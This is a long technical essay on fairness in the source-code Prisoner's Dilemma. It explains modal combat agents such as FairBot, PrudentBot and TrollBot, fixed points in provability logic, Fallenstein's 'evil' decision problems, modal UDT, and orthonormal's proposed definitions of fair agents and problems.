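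With 90 matches against BlueEyedBot and 10 against MetaBlueEyedBot, a brown-eyed program earns 20 by always cooperating and 100 by always defecting. The best blue-eyed program still earns 200. With *b* matches against BlueEyedBot and *m* against MetaBlueEyedBot, the best blue-eyed program outscores the best brown-eyed program by the smaller of 2*b* and *b* + *m*.

If *b* is zero, the gap disappears, so a brown-eyed entrant who knows for certain that BlueEyedBot won't appear can do as well as anyone. If fairness only means that everyone can reach the same best score in a given tournament, the objection succeeds in this case. The ordinary brown-eyed FairBot would still earn half as much as the blue-eyed one, but its programmer could have added the extra line without losing any points.

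On that definition, however, fairness is a property of the whole tournament rather than of the dilemma against MetaBlueEyedBot. If BlueEyedBot joined late, the brown-eyed entrants that had added the line would start losing points because of it, and the tournament would become unfair without any change to MetaBlueEyedBot's code. PrudentBot's test doesn't have this problem, because if DefectBot joined late, programs of either eye colour would earn 1 by defecting against it and 0 by cooperating.

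## How does modal combat keep unfairness out by construction?

Modal combat is the source-code Prisoner's Dilemma restricted to modal agents. MetaBlueEyedBot is not a modal agent, even though it acts only on what PA can prove about two of its opponent's moves and passes the behavioral test. The full definition also limits which third parties an agent may consult, and MetaBlueEyedBot violates that limit.

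### What counts as a modal agent

Barasz and colleagues treat an agent as a formula of PA with one blank, which takes the code number of the opponent. The agent cooperates if the completed formula is true and defects if it is false. An agent X is a *modal agent of rank k* if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

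The inputs to φ are the opponent's move against X and its moves against the agents that X consults. Apart from these inputs, φ may contain only ⊤, ⊥, the box and ordinary logical connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". The words "for every agent Z" mean that X must use the same formula against every opponent.

All four reference programs fit the definition. In this table, p means "the opponent cooperates with this agent" and q means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot".

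| Agent | Formula | Consults | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | Nobody | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | Nobody | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | Nobody | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | DefectBot | 1 |

PrudentBot cannot be rewritten as a rank-0 agent, because by Theorem 4.10 no rank-0 agent gets the same results as PrudentBot against both FairBot and CooperateBot.

An agent's rank is the number of layers of agents it consults, which can differ from the number of nested boxes in its formula. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Its formula, □□p, has one box inside another, but the program consults no agents, so its rank is 0. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction, defines rank by layers of agents but also describes it as the maximum number of nested boxes. These descriptions give different ranks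 for this program and for PrudentBot, which has rank 1 but nests its boxes two deep.

### Keeping predictions inside boxes

A formula is fully modalized if every input in it is inside a box. □p, □¬p and □(p → q) qualify, but p ∧ □p doesn't, because its first p is outside the box. The formulas for CooperateBot and DefectBot qualify trivially, since they have no inputs.

Without this rule, a CopyBot could have the formula p, so that it cooperates exactly when its opponent does, and a ContraryBot could have the formula ¬p, so that it does the opposite of its opponent. If they played each other, their moves would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. If two CopyBots played each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy their formulas, so the formulas wouldn't determine the outcome.

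Barasz and colleagues report the same problem in an earlier approach by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, who looked for stable combinations of strategies that respond to each other's output. Many interesting cases have several such combinations, or none, so the approach doesn't give a program you could run.

Boxes remove the difficulty because a statement can be true without being provable. Putting a box around the input turns CopyBot into FairBot, and turns ContraryBot into an agent with the formula ¬□p, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. A match between these two new agents has exactly one result.

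### Why every match has one result

Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with ContraryBot, and B the statement that ContraryBot cooperates with FairBot. Their formulas give

A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□A.

Substituting one into the other gives A ↔ □¬□A, with A on both sides. A solution to such an equation is a *fixed point*, a statement equivalent to a formula about itself.

Two theorems about provability logic guarantee that these equations have solutions. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is a small system for reasoning about the box without the rest of arithmetic. Whatever GL proves about a formula, PA also proves when you replace the formula's variables with statements of arithmetic. The fixed-point theorem concerns any formula φ(p) in which p occurs only inside boxes. It guarantees a formula ψ that doesn't contain p, such that

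GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

By the uniqueness theorem, any two solutions are also provably equivalent. *A primer on provability logic* points out that the solution can still be written in more than one way, because if ψ works then so does "ψ and ψ". The primer also explains that uniqueness extends to solutions in the full language of arithmetic. Matches need this extension because a program's move is a statement of arithmetic and may not look like a modal formula.

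You can find the solution with a table, using the possible-worlds method that *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applies to matches. The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and □p is true at a world if p is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement is true there, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything.

Since the inputs are all inside boxes, each agent's move at a world depends only on the worlds below it. You can fill in the table from world 0 upwards without making any choices.

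| World | □B | FairBot's move | □A | ContraryBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | C | True | D |
| 1 | False | D | True | D |
| 2 | False | D | False | C |
| 3 and above | False | D | False | C |

At world 0, □A and □B are both true, so FairBot cooperates and ContraryBot defects. At world 1, □B is false because ContraryBot defects at world 0, so FairBot defects. □A is still true there because FairBot cooperates at world 0, so ContraryBot defects again. At world 2, □A is false because FairBot defects at world 1, so ContraryBot cooperates.

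Nothing changes after that. Once a box is false at some world, it is false at every higher world, because they all see the same counterexample. Each box can therefore change only once. If no box changes from one world to the next, none will change later, so a table with two boxes settles by world 2.

The settled row gives the result of the match, provided that PA proves only truths. World 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent, world 1 the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and so on. If PA proves only truths, all of these systems are consistent, so the low worlds don't describe the real situation. FairBot defects and earns 3, while ContraryBot cooperates and earns 0. FairBot defects because PA can't prove that ContraryBot cooperates.

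Written as formulas, the solution is that A is equivalent to □⊥ and B to ¬□□⊥. PA+1 can therefore prove that FairBot defects, and PA+2 can prove that ContraryBot cooperates. Arbital's introduction uses the same pair of agents and reaches an equivalent formula for ContraryBot's move, but then calls it false. That seems to be a slip, because the formula is false only if PA proves its own inconsistency.

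Two of the co-authors wrote a program that computes matches, and LaVictoire and colleagues describe it as efficient. It can be efficient because a match between modal agents leaves no variables open, and its table settles after at most as many steps as there are different boxed statements. By contrast, the primer notes that deciding whether an arbitrary formula is provable in GL is PSPACE-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially with the formula's length in the worst case.

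### Ranks and Russell's types

Matches that involve PrudentBot take more work, because its formula refers to other matches. To find out how X plays Y, you first need to know how X plays the agents that Y consults and how Y plays the agents that X consults. Each of these matches replaces one player with an agent of lower rank, so the process ends. A match between two PrudentBots, for example, depends on how PrudentBot plays DefectBot. That match depends on how DefectBot plays itself, and DefectBot always defects.

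In a footnote, Barasz and colleagues compare this arrangement to Bertrand Russell's theory of types. Russell had noticed that the set of all sets that don't contain themselves leads to a contradiction, since it would contain itself exactly if it didn't. He therefore sorted things into levels and let a set contain only members from lower levels, so that no set can contain itself. Modal agents likewise may consult only agents of lower rank. Here the restriction prevents an infinite regress, in which one agent consults a second, which consults a third, and so on forever, so that no match could be worked out first.

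Since every match has one result, you can treat modal combat as an ordinary game in which each player picks an agent and then collects its score. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that this game has a *strong* Nash equilibrium, one that no player or group of players could profitably abandon. One example pairs FairBot with PrudentBot. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by abandoning mutual defection together.

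### Only the formulas matter

Theorem 4.7 concerns any two modal agents X and Y. It gives a formula, computed entirely from the formulas of X, Y and the agents they consult, that PA proves equivalent to "X cooperates with Y". The proof works upwards from rank 0:

1. By definition, X cooperates with Y exactly when X's formula is true of Y's moves against X and against the agents that X consults.
2. Y's move against X is likewise equivalent to Y's formula, applied to X's moves against Y and against the agents that Y consults. Put that formula in place of Y's move.
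3. The smaller matches with consulted agents involve lower ranks, so their results are already available as formulas.
4. The one remaining unknown is X's move against Y. It now appears on both sides of the equivalence, and on the right-hand side only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem supplies a solution, and by uniqueness X's move is equivalent to it.

For two FairBots, step 2 gives A ↔ □□A, whose solution is ⊤, so they cooperate. The calculation doesn't use either program's text, so it is the same whatever language the programs were written in.

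Rank-0 agents gain nothing by referring to their own moves inside boxes, and Theorem 4.6 extends this result to every rank. An agent's formula may also refer, inside boxes, to the consulted agents' moves against its opponent, and this does not change the agent's rank.

An agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is again FairBot. In symbols, the agent is P ↔ □(P → Q), where P means that it cooperates and Q that its opponent does. If PA proves Q, it also proves P → Q, so the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, PA proves P → Q. PA also proves that this proof exists, and therefore, from the agent's code, proves P. From P and P → Q, it proves Q. The agent therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, which is FairBot's rule.

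References to consulted agents' moves can be eliminated in a similar way. For example, an agent could cooperate with any opponent if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with that opponent. Since PrudentBot's move is equivalent to its formula, the agent is responding to how its opponent plays against PrudentBot and DefectBot. If the previous landlord in the comparison with references had been a modal agent, the new landlord would have learned only about the tenant's own conduct from a good reference. A good reference from the landlord who rented only to blue-eyed tenants also reveals the tenant's eye colour.

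All modal agents are behavioral (Theorem 4.8), so they provably treat any two behaviorally equivalent opponents alike. The proof follows the same steps as the one for MetaBlueEyedBot, with modal third parties in place of BlueEyedBot. Unlike Theorem 4.7, Theorem 4.8 also covers opponents that aren't modal. For example, PrudentBot has to treat CliqueBot the same as a wrapper that always copies CliqueBot's moves, even though CliqueBot would treat the two differently.

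Corollary 4.9 follows at once: since CliqueBot isn't behavioral, it isn't modal.

### Two separate safeguards

Modal combat is fair partly because a modal formula has symbols only for what an opponent provably does. It has none for eye colour, or for comments and other features of the code's text. The entrants nominally read each other's code, but *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* observes that a description of the code's behaviour in provability logic is enough to determine the outcome of their matches.

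BlueEyedBot can't be a modal agent, because the definition requires a single formula for all opponents, and BlueEyedBot acts on □p against blue-eyed opponents and on ⊥ against brown-eyed ones. No single modal formula could replace these two, because BlueEyedBot fails the behavioral test that every modal agent passes.

This protection is easy to lose by accident. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* proposes replacing the logical notation with short programs in a Lisp-like language. Each program would receive its own code and its opponent's, and could call a theorem prover. Programmers would find this easier to work with, and FairBot and PrudentBot would be easy to write. But a program could also search its opponent's code for the comment "blue eyes", so entrants would be fair only if their programmers chose to make them so.

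The vocabulary doesn't exclude MetaBlueEyedBot, whose rule has the form □p ∧ □q. That formula is fully modalized and refers only to moves. It defines a modal agent of rank 1 when the third party is FairBot, and MetaBlueEyedBot when the third party is BlueEyedBot.

The requirement that every consulted agent be modal rules out the biased version. Rank-0 agents consult nobody, rank-1 agents consult only rank-0 agents, and so on, so an agent that reads eye colour can't enter at any rank. orthonormal's remark that the agents in modal combat are fair by construction depends on this requirement as much as on the restricted vocabulary.

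### Why MetaBlueEyedBot is not a modal agent

To exclude MetaBlueEyedBot, you have to show that no modal formula, with any choice of modal third parties, describes its behaviour. Pointing out that its rule mentions BlueEyedBot isn't quite enough, because a rule can mention a forbidden agent and still be equivalent to a permitted one. For example, an agent that cooperates if PA proves "my opponent either cooperates with BlueEyedBot or doesn't" always cooperates, so it is equivalent to CooperateBot.

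Neither orthonormal nor Barasz and colleagues prove this. The derivation below is original to this report and uses only Theorem 4.7 and the eye-colour table from the previous section.

1. Suppose that MetaBlueEyedBot is a modal agent of some rank.
2. The blue-eyed and brown-eyed FairBots are both modal agents of rank 0. They have the same formula, □p, and neither consults anyone.
3. By Theorem 4.7, the formula for MetaBlueEyedBot's move against a FairBot depends only on □p and on the formulas of MetaBlueEyedBot and the agents it consults. These are the same for both FairBots, so a single formula ψ describes both matches.
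4. PA therefore proves that MetaBlueEyedBot makes the same move against both. If PA proves only truths, it really does.
5. But MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates with the blue-eyed FairBot and defects against the brown-eyed one. This contradicts step 4, so MetaBlueEyedBot is not a modal agent.

The behavioral test does not compare the two FairBots, because they aren't behaviorally equivalent. Theorem 4.7 compares them by their formulas, which are identical regardless of what BlueEyedBot does. So all modal agents are behavioral, but MetaBlueEyedBot is behavioral without being modal.

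The same proof excludes every later program in the series that starts with MetaBlueEyedBot, as well as the version of PrudentBot that consults BlueEyedBot instead of DefectBot. All of these programs treat the two FairBots differently. The proof doesn't exclude agents that reward strange behaviour, such as TrollBot, a modal agent that cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

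### JustBot and the outsider

These guarantees concern matches in which both players are modal, and an agent called JustBot shows how much depends on that. JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*:

JustBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

JustBot is a modal agent of rank 1, with FairBot's code built in as its third party. The right-hand side of its rule is the same as FairBot's, so the two agents are behaviorally equivalent, meaning they make the same move against every opponent. They differ in that FairBot looks for a proof about the match it is playing, while JustBot looks for a proof about its opponent's match against FairBot.

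Inside modal combat this makes no difference, because no modal agent can exploit JustBot. Suppose JustBot cooperates with a modal agent Y. Then PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot, so Y does cooperate with FairBot, assuming as before that PA proves only truths. By Theorem 4.8, Y must treat JustBot and FairBot alike, so Y cooperates with JustBot too.

Barasz and colleagues point out that a program outside modal combat can give two modal agents different payoffs for the same move because their texts differ. Their example is a program that cooperates only with the exact text of the FairBot that JustBot consults. PA can prove that this program cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot and JustBot both cooperate with it. FairBot earns 2 because the program cooperates in return, while JustBot earns 0 because the program defects.

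BlueEyedBot can exploit JustBot in the same way, although Barasz and colleagues don't consider this case. Suppose JustBot stores FairBot's code as a number, so that a comment in FairBot's code doesn't also count as a comment in JustBot's. The two programs can then have different eye colours, and JustBot's match with BlueEyedBot has these results:

| JustBot's eyes | Eyes of the FairBot it consults | JustBot earns | BlueEyedBot earns |
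|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | 2 | 2 |
| Brown | Blue | 0 | 3 |
| Blue | Brown | 1 | 1 |
| Brown | Brown | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, PA proves that BlueEyedBot would cooperate with the blue-eyed FairBot, so JustBot cooperates. BlueEyedBot defects because JustBot itself has brown eyes. In the last two rows, PA proves that BlueEyedBot would defect against the brown-eyed FairBot, so JustBot finds no proof of cooperation and both programs defect. Against modal opponents, eye colour would have had no effect.

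Theorem 4.8 still requires JustBot to treat behaviorally equivalent outsiders alike, but it doesn't limit how outsiders treat JustBot. FairBot and PrudentBot are safer against outsiders because each requires a proof about the match it is actually playing. BlueEyedBot can still refuse to cooperate with them because of their eye colour, but it can't exploit them.

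## Can a fair opponent still punish arbitrarily?

Modal combat excludes MetaBlueEyedBot, but it admits agents with equally strange preferences. TrollBot, an example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with DefectBot:

TB(X) = C ↔ □[X(DB) = C]

TrollBot is a modal agent of rank 1, because its formula is fully modalized and it consults only DefectBot. Under orthonormal's rule, a dilemma against TrollBot is therefore fair. But cooperating with DefectBot earns 0 and defecting earns 1, so TrollBot rewards its opponents for choosing the lower payoff in a different dilemma.

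### What TrollBot pays

The scores against TrollBot follow from the formulas:

| Agent | Its move against DefectBot | TrollBot's move | Its move against TrollBot | It earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | 2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | 1 |
| FairBot | D | D | D | 1 |
| PrudentBot | D | D | D | 1 |

PA does not prove that FairBot or PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against both. FairBot and PrudentBot then find no proof that TrollBot cooperates with them, so they defect too.

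TrollBot doesn't check how its opponent treats TrollBot, so some agents can exploit it. One such agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects. This agent provably cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot provably cooperates with it. PA therefore doesn't prove that TrollBot defects, so the agent defects and earns 3.

Arbital's TrollBot example shows that an unexploitable agent can't win cooperation from every agent that is willing to cooperate with some agent. An unexploitable agent must defect against DefectBot, and TrollBot punishes it for doing so. PrudentBot, by contrast, cooperates only with agents that provably defect against DefectBot. The best possible score is 2 against PrudentBot and 3 against TrollBot, but no agent can get both.

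Unlike MetaBlueEyedBot, TrollBot offers every program the same terms. Cooperating with DefectBot loses you one point per match, whatever your eye colour. If you also cooperate with TrollBot, you gain one point per match against it, so the policy raises your total score whenever you meet TrollBot more often than DefectBot.

### Every agent has an enemy

TrollBot illustrates a general result that Barasz and colleagues state without a proof. For any two modal agents X and Y, either they make the same moves against every modal agent, or some modal agent Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. The tables of worlds used to work out matches suggest a short proof:

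1. Suppose that X cooperates with some modal agent W, and Y defects against W.
2. By Theorem 4.7, X's move against W is equivalent to a formula with no variables left open. Its value settles at some world n, so PA+n proves that X cooperates with W.
3. Let Z cooperate exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z is a modal agent because it consults only W, which is modal.
4. Z cooperates with X. It defects against Y, because PA+n can't prove that Y cooperates with W unless it proves something false.

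If X is the one that defects against W, Z can search for a proof of defection instead. Either way, X earns at least 2 from Z and Y earns at most 1. Swapping the roles of X and Y gives an agent that favours Y. So if two modal agents ever behave differently in modal combat, neither can do at least as well as the other against every opponent.

PrudentBot beat FairBot by one point in the four-program tournament because it exploited CooperateBot. If we add an agent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot, FairBot earns 2 from it and PrudentBot earns 1, so they tie on 9 points. With two such agents, FairBot wins 11 to 10. Barasz and colleagues conclude that any useful standard of optimality must allow for third parties that punish an agent for succeeding in a particular match.

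They don't expect TrollBot to arise naturally, and they suggest that PrudentBot may still be "good enough" against the agents you would expect to meet, though they don't know how to formalize that idea. The agent that protects CooperateBot seems less far-fetched than TrollBot, since a programmer might well want to discourage others from exploiting trusting programs.

### WaitFairBot

An opponent can also withhold cooperation without consulting a third party. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K:

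WFB(X) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB) = C])

The superscripts count consecutive boxes. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA and its extensions prove only truths, the consistency condition is true, so WaitFairBot acts like a FairBot that searches in PA+K. But PA+K can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that WaitFairBot cooperates with anyone.

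Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues only sketch the proof, in a footnote, but the tables of worlds show why it works. At worlds 0 to K, the consistency condition is false, so WaitFairBot defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. Suppose an agent X defects against DefectBot at every world above n, and K is greater than n. X's move at world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot and DefectBot are indistinguishable, so X defects against WaitFairBot at world K. WaitFairBot cooperates at a higher world only if X cooperated at world K, so it keeps defecting.

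A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) can cooperate with WaitFairBot for that K, but increasing K defeats this FairBot too. CooperateBot earns 2 from every version of WaitFairBot because it cooperates without waiting for proof.

WaitFairBot has rank 0 and cooperates with any opponent it can prove will cooperate. It causes trouble only because its own cooperation is hard to prove. JustBot poses another difficulty for defining the best agent, since only non-modal agents can exploit it. Barasz and colleagues haven't ruled out a useful definition, and they suggest that agents able to reason about all opponents at once might avoid some of these obstacles.

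### A badge made of behaviour

Fair agents can also form a clique. BadgeBot, an invented example, uses cooperation with DefectBot as its membership badge. It cooperates in two situations:

- PA proves that the opponent defects against BadgeBot.
- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with both BadgeBot and DefectBot.

With BB for BadgeBot, the rule is:

BB(X) = C ↔ □[X(BB) = D] ∨ (□[X(BB) = C] ∧ □[X(DB) = C])

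BadgeBot has the badge itself because it cooperates with provable defectors, foolish as that sounds. PA proves that BadgeBot cooperates with DefectBot, so when two BadgeBots play each other, both have the badge. Each then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove this.

| Opponent | BadgeBot earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| BadgeBot | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
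| FairBot | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 3 |

FairBot would have cooperated with BadgeBot, but BadgeBot defects against it because FairBot doesn't cooperate with DefectBot. This is as arbitrary as defecting against it for having brown eyes, but FairBot's programmer can change how it treats DefectBot. A modified FairBot could cooperate whenever PA proves what its opponent will do, whether that is to cooperate or defect. It would then cooperate with DefectBot, so it would have the badge and earn 2 from BadgeBot. It would still cooperate with the ordinary FairBot, but would score one point less than the ordinary FairBot does in each match against DefectBot or PrudentBot.

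Any agent can adopt this badge on the same terms, whatever its eye colour. A behavioural badge also differs from the agreed strings in the tournament Filan described on AXRP, because a program can contain a string without changing any of its moves.

### Problems that defeat one theory

A single agent can face a similar difficulty without playing against anyone. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the LessWrong user drnickbone poses a problem designed to disadvantage timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. Like Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, a TDT agent chooses for every copy of its decision procedure at once.

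Omega offers the two boxes from Newcomb's Problem, but says it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same choice. Box A always holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the agent took both.

A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent must make the same choice it does, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Other agents can work out that the simulated agent took only box B, so they safely take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Yet Omega never checks who is choosing, and any two players who take the same boxes get the same money. drnickbone contrasts this with a plainly unfair problem called Discrimination, in which Omega treats TDT agents the way Yudkowsky's biased Predictor treats followers of theory Q.

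In another version, the player may take one of ten boxes. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The best a TDT agent can do is pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Everyone else can work this out and take box 1.

A TDT agent with an extra comment in its code might escape the trap by noticing that it isn't the agent Omega simulated. drnickbone objected that Omega could simulate the altered version instead, and that agents that treat their decisions as separate because of small differences in code might end up as brittle as CliqueBots.

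A variant from the discussion removes the apparent bias against TDT. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a follower of causal decision theory, and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. The causal agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000, while the TDT agent takes one and averages $500,000. But the TDT agent would get only $1,000 by taking both, and the causal agent would get $1,000,000 if its theory prescribed taking one. The causal agent comes out ahead only because the TDT agent's one-boxing raises the chance that box B is full for both of them, and its own two-boxing lowers that chance for both.

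*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes how to construct a counterexample to any decision theory, here called XDT. You may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, which contains $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it and nothing if XDT permits it. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that always recommends the transparent box does at least as well as XDT.

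This problem is hard to call unfair. Whoever fills the boxes needs to know what XDT recommends, but nothing about the player. Every player faces identical boxes, so the usual defence of causal decision theory in Newcomb's Problem, that the agents who do better were offered better options, doesn't apply.

Skalse considers the reply that players who know their own theories aren't really facing the same problem, because they draw different conclusions about what is in the box. But this would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's Problem, where players who can predict their own choices also disagree about what is in the box. Another reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. But this makes it hard to explain why a follower of a different theory would also be right to take the opaque box.

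### Evil problems, stated exactly

Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of the modal combat paper, turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem of provability logic. A *modal decision problem* defines each outcome by a formula that depends on the agent's action, and exactly one outcome provably occurs. A *modal decision theory* defines each action by a formula that depends on the outcomes, and the agent provably takes exactly one action. The theory may mention outcomes only inside boxes, which stand for provability, so an agent can reason about its problem but can't run it to see what happens. By the fixed-point theorem, each pairing of a theory with a problem then has one result.

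A decision problem P is *provably extensional* if GL proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. With a and b for the actions of two agents:

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Every problem in which the agent's action appears only outside boxes passes this test. A problem that rewards you when PA *proves* that you take action 1 fails, because two agents can both take action 1 even though PA can prove this about only one of them.

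Fallenstein's theorem applies to every modal decision theory T that has at least two actions and at least two outcomes, ranked from best to worst. For each such T, there is a provably extensional problem on which T gets only the second-best outcome, while a simple alternative theory gets the best. Fallenstein calls these "evil" decision problems and constructs them as follows:

1. Let F(a, b) be a rule that gives the best outcome if actions a and b differ, and the second-best if they are the same.
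2. Use the fixed-point theorem to find an action B for which B ↔ T(F(B, B)).
3. Let the problem be P(a) = F(a, B). Since P(B) is F(B, B), B is the action that T takes on P.
4. T therefore matches B and gets the second-best outcome. A theory that always takes some other action, without any reasoning, gets the best.

The player's action appears in P only outside boxes, so P is provably extensional. P is formally similar to the game in *Functional Decision Theory* that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as Fiona's copy.

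Whether T could have done better depends on what you hold fixed. If you replace T's agent with a different one and keep the problem the same, the new agent can get the best outcome. But if T itself had chosen differently, B would have changed too, and T would still have got the second-best outcome.

### When updateless decision theory does well

Fallenstein also proved a positive result about a modal version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of TDT. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the next-best outcome, and so on. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

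The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

In a provably extensional problem, each action leads to one outcome, whoever takes it. Let φ state which outcome follows from each action. PA+φ then proves that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so modal UDT can find that proof. It can't first find a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome, because it would then take that action and, since PA+φ proves only truths, get an outcome that no agent can get.

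Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later showed that φ doesn't have to describe the particular problem, since searching in PA+n works if n is large enough. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger theorem. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the other theory takes and what outcome it gets.

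These results don't contradict the theorem about evil problems. Once a problem is fixed, you can choose a proof system strong enough for modal UDT to solve it, but modal UDT with that proof system is still a modal decision theory, so it has its own evil problem. Likewise, a strong enough FairBot can cooperate with WaitFairBot for any fixed K, but any fixed FairBot will fail to if K is large enough. By contrast, adding axioms won't help an agent that defects against DefectBot do better against TrollBot, because TrollBot punishes that defection regardless of what the agent can prove.

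The positive result also fails when a problem responds to predictions of the agent's action. Suppose one problem rewards the agent if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another does so if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. An agent can win either problem by always taking the rewarded action, but no modal decision theory wins both. That would require PA to prove that the theory takes different actions in the two problems. PA can't prove this, for the same reason that it can't prove that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent and defects against another.

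According to *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, even a stronger predictor can fail. The predictor searches for proofs in PA+100, and the version of modal UDT it tries to predict uses a stronger system for each new search. Matches between modal agents depend on predictions of this kind, so Fallenstein's theorem doesn't show that any agent is best in modal combat.

### Does "unfair" just mean "evil"?

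In *orthonormal's shortform*, orthonormal asked for a definition of a fair problem, and one commenter replied, "It sounds like you're trying to define unfair as evil." The commenter doubted that distinguishing fair from unfair problems was useful, because an agent should be ready for any observations it might face.

The reply doesn't accurately describe orthonormal's proposal, because it doesn't fit these cases. TrollBot is fair by orthonormal's rule, even though it punishes agents for sensible behaviour. Fallenstein's evil problems are fair in the sense that the same action always brings the same outcome. CliqueBot is unfair, but it cooperates only with exact copies because it has no other way to predict its opponent.

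The symmetrical ultimatum game in *ldt and everything else can be irrational* shows how an agent can be unfair for a good reason. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the total is at most $10, each gets the amount they named, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose one player follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT and UDT. If its opponent is a rock with "$9" painted on it, the LDT agent names $1, so the rock gets $9. Two LDT agents can average at most $5 each, by symmetry. But if someone builds a robot that names $9 to exploit the LDT agent's willingness to accept $1, the agent refuses to accept it.

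A commenter argued that the game falls outside the fair problem class because the rock and the robot name the same amount but get different payoffs. The post's author replied that LDT shouldn't then count as a fair agent either. That seems right if the LDT agent responds to why its opponent names $9, but refusing to reward people for building such robots isn't evil.

The reply applies better to another proposal. In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone said the best suggestion so far was to change the definition of fairness so that these problems counted as unfair. This would exclude problems for defeating a particular theory, even though they treat identical actions identically. Excluding every problem that defeats some theory would also exclude Newcomb's Problem, which defeats causal decision theory.

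orthonormal has separately tried to define something closer to evil. On this definition, blackmail means getting someone to choose A over B by making B less appealing, rather than by making A more appealing. orthonormal admits that the exceptions are "pretty massive", since a contract may also punish one of the options, and so may a commitment to refuse blackmail. The definition doesn't clearly separate TrollBot from PrudentBot either. TrollBot makes it less appealing to defect against DefectBot, and PrudentBot makes it less appealing to cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot seems more reasonable because it asks for the move that earns more in that match, but this is a judgement about which behaviour deserves encouragement, and orthonormal's test for fairness doesn't ask for one.

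## Can fairness be defined outside modal logic?

Modal combat is fair because it admits only agents that search for proofs. But some programs are hard to prove anything about, and Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example. orthonormal's candidate definitions use probabilities instead of proofs, so they could cover these programs. orthonormal lists several doubts about the definitions, some of which turn out to be serious.

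### Four definitions

Each definition uses the ones before it:

1. A *fair environment* is a function F(x₁, …, xₙ) = [X₁, …, Xₙ], which takes one action from each of n players and returns one payoff for each. It may involve chance.
2. An *agent* takes in a fair environment and the list of agents playing in it, including itself. It returns a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each of its available actions.
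3. A *fair agent* is one whose mixed strategy depends only on a finite collection of probabilities P(Fₖ(A₁, …, Aₙ, B₁, …, Bₘ) = [X₁, …, Xₙ₊ₘ]). P is the agent's own estimate, each Fₖ is a fair environment, the As are the players in the present game, and the Bs are outsiders. Every outsider must itself be a fair agent.
4. A *fair problem* is a fair environment with one designated player, in which all the other players are fair agents.

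The third definition lets an agent make predictions about unfair players that are in the game. Without this exemption, FairBot would count as unfair because it predicts how BlueEyedBot will treat it. The formula is about payoffs, although orthonormal's verbal description is about actions. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each pair of moves has its own pair of payoffs.

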